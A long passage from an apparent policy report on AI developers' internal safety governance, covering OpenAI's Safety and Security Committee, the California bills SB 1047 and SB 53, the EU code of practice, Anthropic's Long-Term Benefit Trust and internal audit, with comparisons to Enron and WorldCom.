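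The September changes may have reduced the committee's access to information. In May the outside directors sat alongside Madry, whose team tested the models, and could question him directly. From September, "company leadership" would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, and would have "regular engagement" with people from the safety and security teams. This engagement could be valuable if members could choose whom to talk to and meet them without managers present, but OpenAI did not say whether they could. The 2023 framework had provided one other source, a monthly report that the Preparedness team was to send to both the directors and the company's leaders, but the committee would still get most of its information from management.

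After the department heads left the committee, Kolter was its only machine learning researcher. He was well suited to the role because his research team had found automated ways to get past the safeguards on large language models in 2023. But he also had a university department to run, and neither announcement gave the committee its own staff, budget or computing power. If Kolter doubted a test result, he would have had to ask the company to run the test again. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett proposed could have checked the result for him.

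Outsiders could check very little of what either version of the committee did. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and said that the committee had looked at o1. It did not commit to publishing the committee's later decisions, the reasons for them, or any disagreements among its members. If the committee delayed a model, the public might never hear of it, which would be unfair to the committee and unhelpful to everyone else.

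### What "independent" meant

OpenAI called the restructured committee "an independent Board oversight committee". Business Insider's *Sam Altman is leaving a key OpenAI board* (2024) largely accepted this description. It reported that the group would consist only of independent board members, and that this would be a relief to critics who had doubted whether a committee that included the chief executive could act as a watchdog. heise online, however, called the committee "(almost) independent".

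The committee had become independent of management, and OpenAI deserves credit for that, but not of the company, since all four members sat on the board that appointed them. This remained true after the committee moved to the nonprofit's board. When Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, with Kolter still as chair, the OpenAI Foundation also appointed him to its board.

TIME pointed out that OpenAI had tried something similar before, with the "majority independent" nonprofit board that failed to remove Altman in 2023. Two of that board's former members, Toner and McCauley, had argued in May that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". They wrote this before the committee existed, so they were discussing corporate self-regulation in general, but their argument also applies to the September version. If OpenAI had released a model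 over the committee's objection, the members could have protested, resigned or tried to persuade the full board to act. The announcement gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce OpenAI's promise, and the committee's powers had no firmer legal basis until the state agreements of October 2025.

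## Internal committees as the answer to calls for outside oversight, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI began publicly citing its Safety and Security Committee two days after the board formed it, when Altman and five department heads still sat on it and it could only give advice. Over the next nine months, the company cited the committee to former directors, employees, senators and foreign governments. Several of them had asked for a way for outsiders to check OpenAI's work.

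### What OpenAI told its employees and the Senate

On June 4, 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios reported that about half of them stayed anonymous. Saunders later gave the Senate the full text in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. The phrase probably referred to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it also fits the committee that the board had set up a week earlier.

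They asked the companies to promise not to use contracts that forbid criticism over risk, to support a culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They also asked them to promise an anonymous channel to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.

OpenAI replied that it already had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including an anonymous hotline and the Safety and Security Committee, according to its statement in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). The board had formed the committee to advise on safety decisions, so it was odd to present it as a place to take complaints. The chief executive was a member in June 2024, and an employee who took a complaint there that month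 might also have found the head of his own department on the committee. The reply covered only one of the three destinations the signatories had asked for, the board.

OpenAI also told Android Authority that it supported government regulation and had a history of holding back technology until safeguards were ready. It did not mention outside testing or say that its internal channels were sufficient. A reader could infer from the omission of outside testing that the company thought they were, but its support for regulation suggests otherwise.

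Seven weeks later, five senators asked OpenAI directly about the role of outsiders. In a letter containing twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), they asked whether the company let independent experts test its systems before release, whether it planned to involve such experts in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee", and whether it would commit to giving US government agencies its next model for testing before deployment.

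Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. NDTV (2024) reports that he promised rigorous safety protocols at every stage and cited the committee, which was then conducting its 90-day review. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. This partly answered the senators' question about government testing.

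According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), Kwon also described an employee handbook that allowed staff to report concerns to any government agency. The June reply had left out this route to regulators.

The follow-up letter asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and when products had bypassed safety review. It asked who could veto a release, who could overrule the veto, and whether the agreement with the AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or halt a model. The first set of questions could be answered largely by listing policies, but these required evidence that the policies worked. The letter also cited Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he called it vital that AI companies meet safety requirements that included "internal and external testing prior to release".

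In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It said the committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The September announcement had said that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", but the update omitted that phrase. The omission makes the committee look stronger, although a summary written for a summit is weak evidence that the rules had changed.

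In the same update's section on external testing, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and a network of outside experts, and reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested o1-preview and o1. It took no position on regulation there. OpenAI was therefore presenting its committee as one check among several, which is the complement claim. But the testing was voluntary, so the company had a large say in who tested its models, when and for how long.

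### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google DeepMind did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the employees' letter. Its parent company, Alphabet, has taken a clearer position in disputes with shareholders.

In 2025 the Canadian investor group SHARE asked Alphabet's board to publish an independent third-party assessment of how its targeted advertising affects human rights (*Human Rights Impact Assessment of Targeted Ad Policies*, 2025). The board recommended voting against every stockholder proposal on that year's ballot (Alphabet, 2025). A year later the board opposed all fourteen stockholder proposals, including one on AI oversight, citing the company's existing disclosures, governance and risk management (Quartr, *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary*).

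The board's reply that existing governance is enough comes close to the substitution claim. But the investors behind the AI proposal wanted formal oversight by Alphabet's own directors, so the board was declining more internal oversight. The 2025 proposal did ask for an outside review, but of advertising rather than advanced AI models.

In its statement opposing the AI proposal, quoted by the shareholder coalition ICCR (2026), Alphabet acknowledged that AI could affect areas from privacy to child welfare and civil rights. Yet in October 2025 the company had removed civil and human rights from the written duties of two board committees, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Oversight of those rights had been a formal duty since 2020. Boards that assign duties to committees can also remove them, and outsiders have little say in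 either decision.

Meta's best-known contribution in this period was a letter to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a major AI safety bill. Meta thought the bill would make the state unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. That argument is about cost and location, not whether Meta's internal reviews were good enough.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body that publishes safety practices. The forum is not independent oversight because its members are the developers, even though it is external to any one of them.

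Anthropic came closest to rejecting the claim that internal committees can replace outside oversight. In a letter of August 21, 2024, about the same California bill, chief executive Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that many AI companies had detailed safety plans but that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. This was a significant admission because Anthropic had such a plan itself, though a disclosure rule would also have put pressure on competitors with weaker plans or none.

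When asked about an external oversight body, OpenAI usually named an internal one and left readers to decide whether that was an adequate answer. None of these statements contains an explicit claim that internal committees make independent oversight unnecessary.

### Could internal review be enough?

No developer set out the full case for relying on internal review, so it has to be pieced together. One starting point is Leung's argument in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019) that companies are better suited than governments to solve the collective problems AI creates, and that they have the right incentives. She was discussing companies in general, but similar reasons apply to their committees.

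A developer's staff know the most about its models. They have watched a model through training and know which tests it nearly failed and which safeguards are fragile. An outsider who arrives two weeks before launch has to learn all this from them. Anthropic argued similarly that AI companies were better positioned than most to work out which practices prevent harm. But it concluded that governments should reward good results instead of prescribing methods, and it listed third-party auditors as one way to keep rules adaptable.

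A company that knows how to make a model safe may also be an unreliable judge of whether it has done so. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor. Staff who see a problem may not feel free to report it. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security. Most of the expertise belongs to engineers, so a committee of part-time directors depends on briefings almost as much as an outside assessor would.

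Confidentiality is another reason to keep reviews internal. A full report on how a model helped plan a biological attack would help an attacker, and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are worth stealing. OpenAI warned in its reply to the employees' letter that disclosures could reach "bad actors".

Helen Toner answered this point in her Senate testimony, *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). She described independent auditors as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because companies can show confidential material to a few vetted people without publishing it. Banks and drug companies already do this. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4, so internal secrecy was less secure than it sounded. Compared with that, giving access to five vetted auditors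 adds little risk, although an audit firm holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

A stronger argument for internal committees is that they can act quickly. If a worrying test result arrives on Friday and the launch is on Tuesday, a committee can meet on Monday. A court or legislature cannot act that fast, and an annual audit might come eleven months later. In 2024, OpenAI's own leaders and directors were the people with clear authority to hold back one of its models.

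However, a chance to act early is of little use to a committee if commercial pressure keeps it from acting. Toner said that in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done beforehand, and asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". The company must also submit the launch to the committee. GPT-4 was reportedly tested in India without the joint safety board's approval. According to the Office of Senator Warren, Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pursued the story.

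Outsiders can also act early. In the United States, for example, a commercial rocket launch requires a government license. Outside testers already had access to some AI models before release, but they lacked the authority to stop a release because of arrangements that governments and companies had made and could change.

Directors also have legal duties, whereas an outside tester may have only a contract. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes this "outsized discretion" as a counterweight to the pressure to maximize profits. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its members have an even clearer duty, which *Not For Private Gain* describes as "a sole duty to the mission".

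But a board with discretion to put safety first can also choose not to. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had a duty to the mission as well, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats. Kachwala reports that Toner and Tasha McCauley, in their *Economist* article, treated OpenAI as a failing experiment in self-governance, pointing to Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. The strength of a legal duty also depends on who can enforce it. It protects the public weakly if only the directors or the company's owners can go to court, and if a state official can do so, the argument from legal duty relies on outside oversight.

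The last argument is that outside evaluators are few and unproven, which was true in 2024. Toner herself testified that the science of measuring AI risks was extremely immature and that no neutral, high-quality method existed for settling disagreements. A bad audit could reassure people who ought to be worried.

Internal tests rely on the same immature science, though, so this is a reason to distrust both. OpenAI's committee was also unproven, with only one publicly named review by the end of September 2024. Developers also caused some of the outsiders' weakness. METR had less than a week with o1-preview itself, which is too little time for any evaluator to do its best work. Toner proposed requiring audits for some systems and having a federal authority license the auditors, which would give people a reason to enter the field. It is hard to see how a mature audit profession would develop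 if companies wait for one before accepting audits.

The best of these arguments are timing and the shortage of good evaluators. They are good reasons for a developer to have a strong internal committee, but not for thinking it would catch everything an outsider would.

### The audit duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have settled the question by law in California. Both houses of the legislature passed it in the last week of August 2024. The strictest rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would initially have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations, and to expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and make senior staff responsible for following it.

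From January 1, 2026, developers also had to hire a third-party auditor every year. An earlier set of amendments would have started the audits in 2028, according to the California State Assembly. The auditor would see unredacted material and report on whether the developer was complying. The report had to assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The developer would publish a redacted version, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

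The bill required both internal and outside review, and had the outside auditor examine the internal review. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked about facts the company did not publish: what the committee saw before the release of o1, how long it spent on the material and whether it could have blocked the release.

The legislature would also have required developers to set up an anonymous process for reporting violations and to give the person who made a report monthly updates. Every quarter, developers would have had to share the reports with officers and directors not implicated in them, so a complaint about the chief executive would have reached other people in charge of the company.

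Under SB 1047, the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor that wanted next year's contract would have a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to later proposals for private verifiers, and favors compulsory liability insurance because insurers would have their own money at stake. The bill partly addressed this through state rules for auditors and fines for those who deliberately or recklessly broke them. But a yearly audit would usually come too late to stop a particular launch, and developers would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

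Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) did not argue that its internal committee made an outside audit unnecessary, and mentioned neither the committee nor the audits. Kwon, who signed the letter, argued that the federal government should regulate advanced models because the gravest risks concern national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. He also noted that OpenAI had endorsed a bill in Congress to strengthen the US AI Safety Institute.

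Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because Kwon had objected to making state agencies responsible for enforcement, but Wiener was right that OpenAI hadn't criticised the audit provisions.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, answered the company the next day in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that the federal proposals would not stop a developer from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also argued that SB 1047 mostly required things OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily, the main difference being that developers would have to show the public they were keeping their promises. This argument is hard to answer, because a company that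 is already keeping its promises has less to fear from an audit, apart from the paperwork and the risk of leaks. Kwon's argument about state and federal roles concerns who should oversee developers, so it does not justify having no outside oversight.

Anthropic worried that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, and that poorly designed requirements might draw audits away from the core safety questions. But it thought good requirements could lead to clear standards and a healthy audit profession. Anthropic was not certain, but thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

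Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

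He did not criticize the audit requirement or suggest that companies' own committees could adequately replace it. The veto still removed the requirement without settling whether internal review was enough, so developers continued to review their own models without an outside auditor.

### SB 53 and the EU code of practice

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The California State Assembly (2025) describes amendments, still in the bill in July, that required large developers to undergo annual third-party audits, in line with the recommendations of an expert working group. The final law did not include the audit requirement. The state enacted it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes the final version as a political compromise that favored transparency over tighter controls.

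The California Legislature's *SB 53* relies on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, how internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework, and how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

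A developer could therefore rely almost entirely on an internal committee, provided it described its approach honestly. This disclosure is weaker than an audit because outsiders would be reading the company's own account. But the state can penalize a developer for breaking its published framework, so a promise to have a committee review each major model carries more legal weight once it is in the framework.

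The European Union went further on outside testing. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing serious risks, to name the managers responsible for those risks, and to provide enough staff and money for the work. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models.

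OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act. By signing, the four companies accepted that internal tests should not normally be the only ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that internal safety committees make independent oversight unnecessary.

The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two main cases: if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been properly assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a company that would rather rely on its own committee a reason not to search very hard, and it would be up to the EU's AI Office to detect this.

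## Internal bodies at other developers, 2025 to 2026

The EU code lets each company choose which internal body oversees serious risks. OpenAI uses a committee of directors. At Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, executives or staff usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Who decides at five developers

| Developer and date | Body | Who sits on it | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
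|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Responsibility and Safety Council | Managers; the chief operating officer is a co-chair | Release of a model with dangerous capabilities, if Google gives it the case | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI Safety Council | Led by co-founder Shane Legg | The same, though it mainly recommends safeguards | Company leadership |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Dario Amodei and a member of staff | Any development or release | The board |
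| Anthropic, 2026 | Board of directors | Seven seats, four of them filled by the Trust | Plans that depend on a comparison with competitors' risks | The Trust and the shareholders |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees who own no shares | The same plans; it can also remove most directors | Nobody day to day |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance | Executives or their delegates | Deployment of a high-risk model | Chief executive and board |
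| Meta, 2025 | Senior decision-makers | Executives | Development or release | Chief executive |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | Individual employees | Not specified | Management |

Google DeepMind described its two councils in April 2025. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who worked on responsibility, chaired the one that checks projects against Google's AI Principles. Legg's council studied the risks of AGI. Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached certain dangerous capability levels could go on general release only after a governance body accepted the argument that it was safe. Google named both councils as examples of such bodies. The power to withhold approval is stronger than a power to recommend, but Google did not say which council would take which case, and the people leading them also help run the company.

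Under Microsoft's simpler framework from the same month, executives received the test results with a recommendation and made the final decision, subject to the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight. Meta also left the decision to senior managers, who were supposed to halt development if a model posed a critical risk that they could not reduce. xAI's August 2025 framework made individual employees responsible for particular risks and described no safety committee. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026.

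### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic has published much more than the others about who decides what. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the staff feedback afterwards.

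Anthropic's written process is weaker on this point than OpenAI's, where a committee of directors can delay a release. Anthropic's directors could still intervene after reading the report, but by then they would be reversing a decision the chief executive had already made.

The one important exception is that both the board and the Trust have to approve the report when a comparison with a competitor's model plays a major role in the decision. For example, Anthropic might find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but want to proceed because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model. The exception is well chosen, since a company under commercial pressure would find it persuasive that somebody else will do it anyway. But Anthropic did not say who judges whether the comparison played a major role, and the two executives would be the first to do so.

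According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the policy originally committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped the general commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The policy therefore requires the two executives to pause in fewer cases than before, though they can still choose to do so.

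On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was expensive for a newly listed company, and it counts against the view that developers will never restrain themselves. Amodei announced the decision in an essay. Under the July policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have made it without the board or the Trust, so the pause is better evidence about Amodei's judgment than about the bodies that are supposed to check it.

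### The Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. In explaining why it created the Trust, Anthropic wrote that this legal form did not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". This statement from a developer is a good argument against the view that directors' legal duties are a sufficient safeguard.

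The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Trust as the company's main innovation. The Trust holds a special class of shares with no financial value, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. When former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The Trust's members are chosen more independently than those of any other body in the table.

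However, the Trust mostly acts through the directors it chooses. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's stock market filing. They do have a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

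The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board has been shaky. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now outnumbered the rest. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elected a majority. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. LessWrong user loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. The seat was still empty on October 7. For about five months, Amodei could therefore have settled a vote in which the Trust's directors opposed the others, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

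It is also hard to tell how secure the Trust is. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. The LessWrong post found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Another class of shares lets employees vote on a few matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance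 rather than for AI safety.

If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust falls a little short of independent oversight as defined at the start. Anthropic neither employs nor directs the trustees, but people inside the company could bypass them if enough insiders agreed. This would still be much harder than removing an inconvenient member from an ordinary committee.

### Anthropic's use of outside reviewers

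The Trust gained a more practical power in April 2026, when Anthropic let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Without such a request, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge whether its conclusions are right.

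The terms for reviewers are good. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with only legally necessary redactions. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive will usually have approved it by then. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

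Anthropic also commissions an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not assess whether the decisions were right, so the company would still pass if the two executives followed those procedures but approved a dangerous model.

None of this amounts to a claim that internal bodies make outside oversight unnecessary. Anthropic's policy comes close to rejecting that claim, saying that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are adequate. For now, though, most of the reviewers are Anthropic's own. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

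### What twelve safety frameworks promise

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, reduces and governs risk. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations from the framework, the reason for the score and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagreed with a score could see exactly what to dispute.

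Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the scores were 20% and 75%.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

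These scores reflect only whether a company had made a written commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. OpenAI would have earned the same 90% if its committee had met only briefly twice a year, and a company with an excellent audit department would have scored zero if its framework never mentioned the department. This may also be why the study credited only G42 with a management-level risk committee, even though Google DeepMind had two councils.

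A low score still matters because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and such promises seem hard to violate.

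### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's internal reviewers approved rules for its chatbots that they should have refused. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors what the chatbots could acceptably say. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

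Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He said Meta prohibited such conversations with minors but acknowledged that it had enforced the ban inconsistently.

Stone's reply may well be true, but if the passages contradicted Meta's policies, several departments signed the document either without noticing the contradiction or after objecting without success. The document had gone through review, so a rule requiring review of every document would have made no difference. In the reported test of GPT-4 in India, by contrast, the joint safety board never got the chance to review the model.

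Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. An outsider who saw the same document as the insiders had found an important problem that they had let through. This is one case, and it concerned child safety in a consumer product rather than the catastrophic risks that most frontier safety committees handle. An outside auditor working through 200 pages might also have missed the passages, but would not have been a colleague of the people who wrote them.

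### How internal audit would work

A company can also check its own reviewers. Schuett describes a risk management model with three lines. The first is the product teams, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the product teams. The third is internal audit, which has no operational role and tells the board whether the other two lines are working.

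Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into five stages. At an AI developer, they might go like this:

1. The auditors learn how the company trains, tests and releases its models.
2. They rank what could go wrong, such as a thief copying a model's weights or a manager releasing a model without review.
3. They list everything they could examine that bears on those risks. Auditors call this list the audit universe.
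4. The head of internal audit proposes which items to examine in the coming months, and the board approves the plan.
5. The auditors carry out each audit and report what they find to the board.

If the plan includes the release process, the auditors could take the ten most recent models that customers or staff are using and ask, for each one, when the safety committee saw the test results and whether the company released the version it had tested. Because they would start from the models in use rather than the committee's agenda, they would also find any model that nobody had submitted, which a safety committee cannot easily do for itself.

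Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of auditing. Audits of the models, such as checking whether a test for dangerous capabilities measures them, give the most direct information about danger. But they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay current longer. Audits of governance, including safety committees and the power to override them, are the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. Developers also have the least outside help with governance audits, since groups such as METR and Apollo Research mostly test models. Anthropic's yearly procedural check is a partial exception.

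Annual audits can fall behind model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between annual audits. They suggest auditing some things more often than others, with quick reviews when something changes. Giving auditors more access also increases the risk of leaks. To reduce that risk, a company could let them read sensitive material only in a secure room, or only for a limited time.

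In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That was probably right, but the company was assessing its own work, and an internal audit team would have given the board a second opinion.

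### How managers can capture the auditors

Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit. This can happen without anyone ordering a cover-up. The head of audit may hope for a promotion, and the chief executive will have a say in who gets it. Managers may be slow to hand over documents, or may ask to see a draft and talk the auditors into changing "serious failure" to "area for improvement". After a few years, the auditors learn which subjects cause trouble and stop putting them in their audit plan.

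To protect auditors' independence, the board usually appoints the head of audit, sets the budget and meets the auditors without managers present. Gomez and colleagues also discuss hiring an outside firm to do all the work, which makes the auditors more independent but exposes more secrets. In a mixed arrangement, an employee leads the function and brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors may struggle to stay independent particularly at fast-moving companies led by their founders, which describes several AI developers.

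Internal audit is also limited by reporting to the board, which leaves it well placed to find fault with managers but not with directors. Better protection would not change this. If OpenAI's auditors concluded that its safety committee was too timid, they would have to report that to the board on which the committee's members sit.

### Why company accounts need both kinds of check

Company accounting has faced the same problem for much longer. A listed company in the United States must have an audit committee of independent directors and must also have an outside firm audit its accounts. The committee does not replace the firm. One of the committee's main duties is to hire the firm, set its pay and oversee its work, so that the managers who prepare the accounts do not choose who checks them.

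Congress wrote these duties into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after two very large frauds. Enron, an energy company, had an audit committee of outside directors, chaired by an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. In 2000, Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Neither the committee nor Andersen stopped the fraud. The committee depended on what managers and auditors told it, and Andersen stood to lose a lot of consulting income.

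Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, also missed billions of dollars in false accounting at WorldCom, a telephone company. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team found it in 2002, although the chief financial officer, to whom she reported, had asked her to postpone the work. She took the matter to the audit committee, and WorldCom disclosed a $3.8 billion misstatement that June.

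WorldCom shows that outsiders don't always see more than insiders. An AI developer's own staff might well find a flaw that a visiting evaluator had missed. But Cooper's discovery could easily have been suppressed if she had been less stubborn, and oversight should not depend on one employee's persistence. The 2002 law strengthened both internal and external oversight. It barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made them change the lead partner every five years and created a public board to inspect them. It also required audit committees to set up a channel for anonymous complaints from employees.

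The comparison with AI is imperfect because accountants have detailed standards for a correct set of accounts, while AI evaluators have nothing comparable for a safe model. In its policy, Anthropic similarly describes its outside reviews as an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for them.

Anthropic is now subject to the accounting rules. Because its founders hold most of the votes, Nasdaq classes it as a "controlled company" and does not require a majority of its directors to be independent. It must still have an independent audit committee, and an outside firm must audit its accounts every year. An outside review of its Risk Reports is compulsory only when conditions set by Anthropic apply or when the Trust asks for one.

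## The state agreements of October 2025 and the committee's record of delaying releases

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and could abolish it at any time. The board gave up much of that freedom in October 2025. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, and both made the committee one of their conditions.

### Why the states had a say

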